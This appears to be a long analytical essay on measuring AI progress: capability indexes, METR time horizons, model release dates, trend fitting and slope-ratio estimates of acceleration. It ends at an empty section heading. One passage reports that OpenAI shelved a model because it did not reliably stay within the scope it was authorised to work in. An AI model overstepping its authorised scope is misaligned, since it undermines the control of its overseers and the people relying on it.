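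Epoch AI partly addresses this problem by publishing separate scores for some fields. A mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with a general ECI of 170. On 16 September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 overall and 167 for software engineering. A company that used the general score to choose a model for its programmers would have picked Astra over Fable, even though Fable scored three points higher for software engineering.

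A single overall score can mislead about the pace of progress because it depends on the mix of tests. Suppose a new model is ten points better than its predecessor at software and no better at mathematics. If half the tests cover software and half cover mathematics, its overall score might rise by about five points. Adding more software tests would make the same improvement look larger. A faster rise in the score may therefore mean that developers have shifted their effort to the kinds of work it covers best.

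A more basic objection is that, even if there is only one capability, equal steps on the index may not be equal increases in it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. Epoch AI says that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but this depends on the assumed shape of the curve. A different curve could keep the models in the same order while changing the distances between them. The order of models is therefore much more reliable than a claim of acceleration, which depends entirely on those distances.

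### Using human working time as the scale

METR's time horizon has more meaningful units. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the length of task that a model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50% time horizon of two hours means METR expects the model to succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. The model itself may finish much sooner.

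The original collection had 170 tasks in software and research engineering, ranging from actions that take seconds to projects that take hours. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure. METR times people on the tasks and runs each model about eight times on each one. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

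chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%, which equals h × 0.25^(1/β). For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 80% horizon is 2.5 hours if β is 1 and one hour if β is 0.6.

METR doesn't measure the 50% and 80% horizons separately but reads both from one fitted curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that this curve is very sensitive to how models do on very easy tasks. If a model fails a few of them, the curve becomes shallower, which tends to lower the 80% horizon and raise the 50% one. For recent models, other reasonable curves reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. An independent reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t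 distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude. The 50% horizon is safer to use, though its margin of error is often a factor of two in either direction because there are so few tasks.

Unlike an ECI score, a time horizon means something on its own, without comparison to other models, and a new competitor's results don't change it. But it depends on the chosen tasks, which are mostly about software, and two tasks that take a person equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model. The two scales are still closely related. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

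### Where METR's tasks run out

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually completes and enough that it usually fails. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 in January and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. None of the tasks takes longer than 30 hours. On its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

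A calculation with the formula shows why. Suppose β is 0.6 and the fitted curve is based mainly on how a model does on tasks that take about 16 hours:

| Success rate on 16-hour tasks | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 60% | 31 hours |
| 70% | 66 hours |
| 80% | 161 hours |

With ten such tasks, solving eight instead of six would raise the estimate from 31 to 161 hours. The collection has no tasks of either length to check the estimate against.

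In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours, and did not consider them robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of more than four doublings, or over a year of progress at recent rates. Only the lowest is within the range the tasks can measure. The other two are extrapolations to tasks more than twice as long as any METR had timed. Whether progress appeared to have stalled or sped up would depend largely on which of the three was used to extend a trend.

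METR still listed Time Horizon 1.1 as current in August 2026, and *Notes*, its page for less formal research, lists no successor up to 16 November. The page does list a July survey of other ways to measure AI agents, including how their performance changes with the amount spent on them. Extending the present method would be expensive, because having three experts attempt each of ten 100-hour tasks would take 3,000 hours of skilled work. Measuring a model that could complete most of those tasks would soon require longer ones.

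## Which date counts as a model's launch

An estimate of pace needs a date for every score, and one model can have at least seven:

- End of training, though developers often go on adjusting a model afterwards.
- First internal use, when the developer's own staff start working with the model.
- Outside testing, often in confidence.
- Announcement.
- Restricted access, for selected partners or customers.
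- General access, for anyone who signs up or pays.
- First leaderboard entry, sometimes months after launch.

The order of these stages varies, and a model may never reach some of them. The ideal date for measuring progress would be the capability date, the day a model with a given ability first existed. The end of training is closest to it, but developers seldom publish that date, so the earliest evidence available is often the first internal use or an outside test.

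The main trackers use release dates. Epoch AI fits its index trends to them, and METR plots its time horizons against them. Release dates are public and roughly comparable between companies, but a model can have more than one plausible date. One Epoch AI table gives both a release date for the tested version and a publication date. For OpenAI's o3, these are 16 April 2025 and 20 December 2024, almost four months apart. A copy of Epoch AI's model data on DataHub, a site that hosts public datasets, defines the publication date as the day the model "was published or released", so it could mark either event.

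### Three dates for one Gemini

Epoch AI has used three dates for the March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its table of benchmark results lists an experimental release on 25 March and a preview release on 31 March. Its September 2026 trend analysis uses 31 March, while its earlier analysis of whether progress had sped up uses 9 April.

The choice affects how long o1, the previous leader on the Epoch Capabilities Index, stayed at the top, and how long Gemini led before o3 passed it:

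| Date for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Length of o1's lead | Length of Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2025 | 98 days | 22 days |
| 31 March 2025 | 104 days | 16 days |
| 9 April 2025 | 113 days | 7 days |

Epoch AI reports that no model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days or more. For o1, that is true only if the first date is used. Using publication dates would change the result far more, cutting o1's lead to 15 days, from 5 December 2024 to o3's publication on 20 December. However, the o3 that OpenAI released in April may have differed from the one it announced in December.

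A larger error is possible when a table combines several versions of a model. The earlier of the two trend analyses has one row for Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a score of 132.3 and a date of 24 May 2024. The later one has separate rows for the May version, at 127.2, and the September version, at 132.7. The earlier table therefore seems to pair the September version's score with the May version's date, which is four months too early. A six-day difference hardly affects a two-year trend, but a four-month error in a leading model's date could easily affect an estimate of when progress sped up.

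### Three models from 2026

The gap between a model's capability date and its launch can be long, and some models never get a general launch.

| Model | Earliest known use or test | First access for outside users | General access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use from 24 February; METR tested it in March | Selected partners, announced 7 April | None at launch; Claude Fable 5, a newer model, followed on 9 June |
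| GPT-6 Astra | Internal work under way by 7 August | Selected organisations, from 3 September | Planned for the following days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests before 28 September | None planned before October | October release shelved |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, is dated 7 April. By then, the company's staff had been using an early version for six weeks. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, pointed out that Anthropic had not released the model that day. It had given access to a small group of partners so that software companies could fix weaknesses before models with similar hacking abilities became common. According to Epoch AI, those partners were already using the model before the 7 April announcement.

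METR added the early version to its chart on 8 May, about two months after testing it. Epoch AI's benchmark table also lists the early version, but without a date or an index score, so a trend based on that table would leave it out. Restricted models can have effects outside the developer well before a general launch. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. It sees this as a sign that AI is finding vulnerabilities at scale, although Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart also came out that month.

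Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available but gave Mythos 5, another version of the same model, only to a small number of trusted partners. A single launch date is reasonable for both versions, but their scores on hacking or biology tests may differ. An analyst who pairs Mythos 5's score with Fable 5's general access would be describing a product that most customers couldn't get.

OpenAI released Astra in stages. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 7 August) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on the model until it met stricter controls. On 3 September, OpenAI began giving selected organisations access and promised it to paying ChatGPT users in the coming days. The dates of restricted and general access were therefore probably close together, but the model had existed for at least 27 days before either.

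GPT-6.1 Astra has no launch date. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) said that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within the scope it was authorised to work in. The model clearly existed by late September, but its later version number does not establish that it was more capable than the earlier Astra. If it was, a record of launches would miss an improvement that OpenAI had already made.

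### How delays change the slope

Suppose one model launches seven months after another and scores 12 points higher. Measured by launch dates, the pace is about 21 points a year. But if the later model was ready two months before its launch, and the earlier one launched as soon as it was ready, the gain took five months and the pace was about 29 points a year.

If both models waited two months, the pace is still 21. What matters is how much the delay changed:

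time between capability dates = time between launches − (later model's delay − earlier model's delay)

When delays before launch are getting longer, launch dates make progress look slower than it was, and when delays shorten, for example because a developer releases a model it had been holding back, progress looks faster. The effect is much smaller over long periods. A gain of 28 points over two years is 14 points a year, and shortening the period by two months raises that only to about 15.

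A safety hold delays the launch of a model that already exists, so the launch date is later than the capability date, whereas a pause in training delays the capability itself. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). If a trend flattened after such a pause, the slowdown would be real, but it would reflect the company's decision and wouldn't show that further progress had become harder.

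Correcting for delays is difficult because a model may keep improving before its release. The early Mythos Preview that Anthropic's staff used in February was not necessarily as good as the version partners had in April. If it was worse, giving the April score a February date would overstate the pace of progress. The safest approach is to use the date of the version tested, then recalculate the pace with the earliest plausible date to see how much it changes. Analysts also need to treat every developer alike, because including one company's unreleased models while dating its rivals' models by public launch would favour that company.

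Developers can also delay a launch for commercial reasons, and a rule that applied only above a certain score would give them another reason to wait.

### More launches from more developers

People also use the frequency of launches as a sign of pace. If three laboratories each launch a model every 60 days, the industry launches one every 20 days on average. If two more laboratories join at the same rate, the average interval falls to 12 days, although no laboratory has become faster.

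Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted 67 flagship releases from seven developers between 14 March 2023 and 16 July 2026. The average gaps, in days, were:

| Period | All seven developers | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, from March | 38 | – | – |
| 2024 | 29 | 116 | 103 |
| 2025 | 14 | 55 | 52 |
| 2026, to 16 July | 8 | 29 | 35 |

Segreto notes that the combined gap between launches would reach one day around 2029 if it kept halving each year, but he attributes the industry-wide trend largely to more companies joining the race. Judging by his figures, that seems to be only part of the explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, the combined rate rose from about 13 launches a year to about 46. Roughly half of that increase came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not new and together went from about seven launches a year to 23.

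These figures depend on what counts as a flagship. Epoch AI's list of releases also gives an average gap of 29 days for Anthropic in the first half of 2026, but only if the count includes the mid-sized Sonnet models and leaves out Mythos Preview. Without the Sonnets, the gap is 41 days. OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-5.6 were 51 days apart on average, while Segreto gives 35. He also writes that Meta had shipped no frontier language model since April 2025, but Epoch AI lists Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 and an update on 9 July. Adding these two releases would barely change the combined gap, but Meta would no longer have the 15-month gap that Segreto reports.

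Even a correct count of launches doesn't measure how much each model improved. A developer that used to release one model with a six-point gain can instead release three with two-point gains in the same time, launching three times as often while progressing at the same rate. Segreto suspects that companies did something like this when they stopped saving improvements for an annual flagship. He points out that they can make this change only once, so the gap between launches may not keep halving.

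Epoch AI's September data are consistent with smaller gains per launch. The first two reasoning models to lead its index, o1-mini and o1, each raised the record by about six points. The next 11 leaders raised it by an average of 1.8 points. Frequent small gains can still add up to fast progress, so the pace depends on both the number of launches and the gain per launch.

### Seven weeks at the top

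Competition can also be measured by how long each model keeps the lead. According to a count Epoch AI published on 2 July 2026, GPT-4 led Epoch's index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then to June 2026, 17 models held the lead, starting with Claude 3 Opus, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* described this as the lead changing hands 17 times, and as a sign that competition had become much fiercer. Epoch AI's September data also have 17 leaders after GPT-4, but the lead passed from one company to another only nine times. The other eight times, OpenAI replaced its own model. OpenAI led without interruption for 216 days in 2025, from o3 to Gemini 3 Pro, and for 180 days from December 2025 to June 2026. Its individual models led only briefly, partly because it kept replacing them.

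Some of the changes are also too small to be certain. ProPakistani (2026), a Pakistani technology news site, reported in June that Fable 5 had taken the lead from GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In the scores used for the July count, GPT-5.5 Pro led again, 161.3 to 161.0. In September it trailed, 161.7 to 162.5. The two models' credible intervals overlap almost completely in every edition that gives them.

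A one-point difference in score can change how long a lead lasts as well as which model leads. On the September scores, GPT-5.5 Pro led for 47 days, and Fable 5 had led for 84 days when Epoch AI took the data on 1 September. If Fable 5 had scored one point less, GPT-5.5 Pro would have led for all 131 days, the longest lead since GPT-4's. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new lead and acknowledges that several leads would be longer if it counted only statistically significant changes. The contrast between GPT-4's year-long lead and the shorter leads that followed probably holds, but small differences in length between recent leads mean very little.

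### Launches that come together

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. In September, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on the 1st, Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash on the 2nd and OpenAI launched Astra on the 3rd. The companies may have been responding to one another, but the dates alone don't establish that.

Some launches will coincide by chance. Segreto's 23 releases from 2026 fell within about 140 working days. If companies chose those days at random, between one and two pairs of rival launches would share a date on average, so the coincidence on 5 February is unremarkable.

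The September cluster is less likely to be chance. If three particular companies each launched once a month on a random working day, all three launches would fall within three working days about once every two years. But seven or more companies were launching models, which makes many groups of three possible, so an occasional cluster is not surprising. Google's launch also fits its recent pace. Its previous two Flash models came out on 21 July and 13 August, 23 days apart, and the new one followed 20 days later.

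Astra's timing had at least one documented cause inside OpenAI, the stricter controls the company was putting in place in August. OpenAI could also have been responding to Anthropic. A company can't build and test a model in two days, but it can choose when to announce one that is ready. Showing that OpenAI reacted would take more than the dates, such as a company statement or reliable reporting that it moved its announcement because of a rival.

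When models launch close together, small differences in launch dates or scores can also change a count of leading models. In the scores used for Epoch AI's July count, both models launched on 5 February scored higher than the previous leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.3 Codex was 0.3 points ahead of Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had launched Opus 4.6 a day earlier, it would have been the leading model for one day. On the September scores, Opus 4.6 would not have led even then, because it was 0.1 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro.

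## Fitting a trend and testing whether it has sped up

Once every model has a score and a date, the simplest way to estimate the pace of progress is to fit a straight line:

score = a + b × t

Here t is the time in years since a starting date, a is the level on that date and b is the pace in points a year. Analysts usually choose a and b by least squares. Models near either end of the period influence the slope most, which is a problem because the newest scores are also among the most likely to change.

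### Which models to include

Epoch AI and METR usually fit the trend line only to models that scored higher than every earlier one. A line through all models would flatten if developers released more small ones, even if the best models kept improving. For example, on 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which Epoch AI puts at 150.0, 145.9 and 141.1 on the ECI. Nano scored lower than o1 had eight months earlier, because OpenAI built it to be small and cheap.

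A trend fitted only to record-setters can be distorted by luck, because a model with a luckily high score is more likely to set a record, and more launches mean more chances of a lucky score. Periods with frequent launches also get more weight in the fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore used four versions of its data: the record-setters, the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the best score available on each day, and the records joined by straight lines. The last version was designed so that a faster rate of launches wouldn't by itself look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four.

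### One slope or two

To test for a change of pace, an analyst can let the line bend once, at a break date T:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − T)

The line's slope is b before the break and b + c after it. Epoch AI fitted this line to the 17 models that set ECI records between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 break dates and kept the one with the smallest total squared error. It then refitted the line to randomly resampled data to see how much the estimates varied.

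| | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Ratio of the slopes | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Break date | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Epoch AI describes this as a 90% acceleration, although these slopes give 85%. The same method gives a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, beginning in October 2024.

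A line with a bend always fits at least as well as one without, so Epoch AI compared the two using criteria that penalise extra parameters. On one of these, the Akaike information criterion, the bent line was 13.5 times better supported. That figure is probably too high, because the standard small-sample correction would cut it to about four at most, and the criterion counts a search through 5,000 dates as a single extra parameter. The bent line also scored better in 90% of the resampled datasets, or about 80% on a stricter criterion.

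The size of the speed-up depends heavily on a few old models. Four of the 17 records date from December 2021 to March 2022, and their scores are very uncertain (the interval for DeepMind's Gopher runs from 82 to 110). Without these four, the same calculation with the same break date gives 2.7 points a year before the break and 16.2 after it, a sixfold speed-up. Epoch AI says that leaving out the early models doesn't substantially change its conclusions. Progress does still speed up without them, but by much more than the near doubling Epoch AI reported.

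The April date is also weak evidence about the cause. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, first appeared in September 2024. If they made scores jump that month, a trend line that can bend but not jump would have to bend before September to fit the higher scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro also appears to be misdated by four months, which would make the estimated break earlier.

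### Forecasting scores the fit didn't use

A curve can fit old scores well and still forecast badly. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to the models released before a cutoff date and predicted the scores of later ones. It then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated the test. Its main measure was the typical error over the next six months:

error = √(average of (actual score − predicted score)²)

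The study tested eight curves:

| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | A jump, a new slope or both |
| Line with an optional break | One slope or two | A change of pace if the data support one |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises by equal steps |
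| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Pace keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + b × e^(ct) | Pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite on a set date |

Epoch AI ran them on four measures of capability:

| Measure | Based on | First cutoff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | Many benchmarks | June 2024 | Sped up |
| METR's 50% time horizon, as a logarithm | Software tasks | January 2024 | Sped up |
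| Mathematics index | MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, OTIS Mock AIME and MathArena | September 2024 | Sped up |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks | January 2025 | Constant pace |

Across the three measures that sped up, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. Several other upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures. Epoch AI dropped observations to see whether a different trend would then forecast best, and concluded that it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The study is therefore good evidence that progress since 2023 hasn't followed a single straight line, but only weak evidence for any particular alternative.

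The reasoning split also had the unfair advantage of hindsight. Epoch AI chose it in 2026, knowing that reasoning models had done well, while a forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to try it. The three measures are also not independent confirmations, because the ECI draws on some of the same mathematics tests and now includes METR's time horizons.

WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their recent training on such conditions, which may be why progress on WeirdML didn't speed up. But the data cover only about a year before the reasoning era, so the test could easily have missed a change.

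The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it hasn't. He reports that inside OpenAI, the length of real research tasks that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short period for measuring a trend, and real tasks are harder to score consistently. Still, his comparison is a good reason not to assume that faster progress on benchmarks means faster progress in all work.

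### Fourteen points a year against six

Epoch AI repeated the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models with data from 1 September 2026. Scores rose by 14 points a year across the 13 record-setting reasoning models and by 6 points a year across the ten record-setting non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning group starts with GPT-4 and ends with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, after which Epoch AI counts every model as a reasoning model. Some of the ten set records only among non-reasoning models. GPT-4.5, for example, scored five points lower than o1, which was already out.

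The pace of non-reasoning models changed a lot around their 6-point average. They gained almost nothing in the year after GPT-4, then rose 11 points, from 126.5 in February 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) to 137.6 a year later (GPT-4.5). That is not far below the pace of the reasoning models, so reasoning probably doesn't explain all of the speed-up, unless the later non-reasoning models benefited from the same changes in training.

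The reasoning line closely predicted the score of its first new model, GPT-6 Astra. For the launch date, 3 September, it predicted 165.3, with a 90% interval of 162.0 to 170.8, and Astra scored 166. One success inside such a wide interval doesn't prove that the trend is straight, but it gives no sign of a further speed-up or a slowdown.

### How the window changes METR's doubling time

METR's 50% time horizon has grown roughly exponentially, so its pace is usually given as a doubling time:

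doubling time = days between two models × ln 2 ÷ ln(later horizon ÷ earlier horizon)

In January 2026, METR (2026) gave three doubling times for its enlarged task collection:

| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth in a year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

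For the longest window, METR kept the old estimates of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, because it hadn't rerun them on the new tasks.

The shorter windows give faster rates partly because growth seems to have sped up and partly because they leave out slow periods. From GPT-4's first version in March 2023 to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the time horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, which is one doubling every 151 days. GPT-4's November 2023 version had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, so starting there leaves out almost eight months in which the horizon barely grew, and the doubling time falls to 116 days. METR's figures come from lines fitted to more models, but the choice of window affects them in the same way.

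An analyst who picks the start date after looking at the chart can get almost any rate within a wide range. It is safer to report several windows, or to fix one in advance and test the trend on models released later. The original seven-month doubling time, which METR published in March 2025, did badly on that test. It implied growth of about two and a half times over the next nine months, but METR (2026) put the actual growth at about sixfold.

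The measured trend also depends on the tasks. Changing them cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. People had been timed completing only five of the 31 longest tasks, so the times for the other 26 are estimates.

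The January figures also contain an error that METR fixed on 3 March 2026. An unneeded penalty in the calculation had made every model's success curve too shallow (METR, 2026). This raised the time horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so growth looked too fast. The fix cut recent horizons by up to 20%, which is only a third of a doubling, or about 5% of the growth between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, so it matters little over several years. Poleg gives later doubling times of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023, based on METR's results file, which runs to April 2026. Those figures reflect newer models as well as the fix.

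Doubling times are generally more reliable than the horizons they are calculated from. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The doubling time depends on the ratios between horizons, so an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels out. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could cause an error that grows with task length and so doesn't cancel.

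An error in measuring just the latest model can also distort a short trend. Leaving out METR's publicly available tasks reduces the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7, a difference equal to two months of progress at the fastest rate in the table.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment, and when they designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful. Because the smaller change in January moved the result so much, doubling times from the new tasks shouldn't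 be used to extend the older series unless some models have been measured on both sets of tasks.

### Capability has no natural unit

All these tests assume a scale on which equal steps mean equal progress. Temperature has such a scale, but capability doesn't, and the same models can speed up on one scale and not on another. Suppose the 50% time horizon starts at one hour and doubles every four months. The last column uses METR's formula for success, with β set to 1:

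| Month | Time horizon | Doublings so far | Success rate on four-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 0 | 20% |
| 4 | 2 hours | 1 | 33% |
| 8 | 4 hours | 2 | 50% |
| 12 | 8 hours | 3 | 67% |
| 16 | 16 hours | 4 | 80% |

Progress is steady when measured in doublings, which is why METR's chart shows a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Measured in hours, it accelerates, with a gain of one hour in the first four months and eight in the last four. Measured by success rate, it speeds up and then slows down. All three descriptions are correct, so the claim that "AI progress is accelerating" is incomplete without a scale.

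Hours are easy to interpret, but they aren't necessarily a better measure of capability than doublings, since they count the step from 8 to 16 hours as equal to all progress from zero to 8. It isn't clear that doublings are equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI models to estimate how task length relates to difficulty for AI. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's original tasks, the time horizon rose from 9 minutes for GPT-4o in November 2024 to 39 minutes for o1 a month later, and much of that increase fell within the range where difficulty barely rises. The growth during 2025 was above that range, so the small rise in difficulty there can't explain it.

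The best reply to this objection is that a sudden change of pace shows up on any reasonable scale. Suppose true capability is some smooth, increasing function f of the score, whose shape nobody knows. Then:

pace of capability = f′(score) × pace of score

Here f′ is the capability gained per extra point at that score. The score is almost the same just before and just after a break, so f′ is too. If the pace in points suddenly doubles, the pace of capability also doubles, whatever f is. A break from an earlier trend on a fixed scale can therefore reflect a real change in the pace of capability, and it helps in forecasting scores on that scale.

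However, this reply covers only when the break happened. It can't establish that progress at 160 points is twice as fast as it was at 125, because a point may have been worth more or less at 125. It also doesn't support claims of gradual acceleration, because a different scale can straighten a gentle curve. And Epoch AI couldn't clearly distinguish a sharp break from a gradual bend.

The scale must also have stayed fixed. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning came into use around the time reasoning models appeared, so the changing mix of tests may explain part of the bend in the ECI.

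### A jump or a new slope

A model can score far above the trend because progress has sped up or because of a one-time gain. Suppose a score normally rises by six points a year, and a new training method adds five points once. The score rises by 11 points in the year the method is introduced and by six the year after.

Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models shows both a jump and a steeper slope. It starts on 12 September 2024, about five points above the line for other models. By September 2026 it was about 20 points above where that older line would have been. The steeper slope accounts for the additional 15 points, so most of the evidence for a lasting change came well after the first reasoning models.

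In the spring of 2026, Claude Mythos Preview seemed to represent six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own index, which again raised the question of whether the trend had sped up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the jump was most likely a fluke, Anthropic catching up after lagging behind, or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model, and a developer can't increase size that much every few months. Todd proposed checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend.

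One or two models may be enough to rule out a fluke, but they can't separate a jump from a new slope. For n models launched at equal intervals of d years, the standard error of their slope is:

standard error = s ÷ (d × √(n(n² − 1) ÷ 12))

Here s is the typical distance of a model from the line, about 1.2 points for Epoch AI's reasoning models. They set records roughly every two months, which gives:

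| Models, including the one that jumped | Time covered | Standard error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 10 points a year |
| 3 | 4 months | 5 points a year |
| 4 | 6 months | 3 points a year |
| 7 | 12 months | 1.4 points a year |

Analysts usually want the difference between two slopes to be at least two standard errors. Distinguishing a slope of 14 points a year from one of 6 therefore takes about three models released after the jump, while detecting a rise from 14 to 17 takes about six models, or a year of releases. These are minimums because the calculation assumes that the old slope is known exactly and that the errors are independent.

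On Epoch AI's index, the scores of models after Mythos Preview don't suggest a new slope. Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the reasoning line in June, and Astra was less than a point above it in September. The index has no score for Mythos Preview or for most models that developers keep for internal use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos, but that its internal models suggest a steeper slope.

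## Measuring one developer's pace with its unreleased models

Only developers can test most of their unreleased models. Anthropic scores its released and unreleased models on AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks to public ones, so a score of 160 on AECI isn't equivalent to 160 on Epoch AI's index.

To see whether its progress has sped up, Anthropic fits a line with one bend to the scores of its best models over time and compares the two parts:

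slope ratio = points a year after the break ÷ points a year before it

A ratio of 2 means that the pace doubled. Moving the break can change the ratio a great deal.

### Two answers from one launch

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave results for different break dates:

| Break at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio | Best models after the break |
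|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 | Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 | Mythos Preview |

The pace before the break is almost the same in both rows. The pace after it more than doubles when the break moves from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, because the slope then depends on Mythos Preview alone. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after Opus 4.6, so one extra point on Mythos Preview's score would add six points a year to the slope, compared with about two when the break is at Opus 4.5. Errors of a point or more are normal on such indexes.

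The later break is also more sensitive to the choice of dates. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after the launch of Opus 4.6. Dating Mythos Preview by that first use and Opus 4.6 by its launch would more than triple the slope.

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7. It scored one point above the trend through Opus 4.6, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 didn't beat Mythos Preview's score, so it had no direct effect on the slope ratio. In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic put the slope of the older trend at 13.6 points a year, down from 15.7 in the Mythos Preview card, though both trends ended at the same model. Using the lower baseline raises any slope ratio by about 15%, even if recent progress is unchanged.

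Anthropic's later estimates were much closer to 1.86 than to 4.28. In September, according to Zvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7. Because the 1.5 was a lower bound, the two figures don't show that the pace rose between the cards, but they suggest that the ratio based on a single later model was far too high.

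### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

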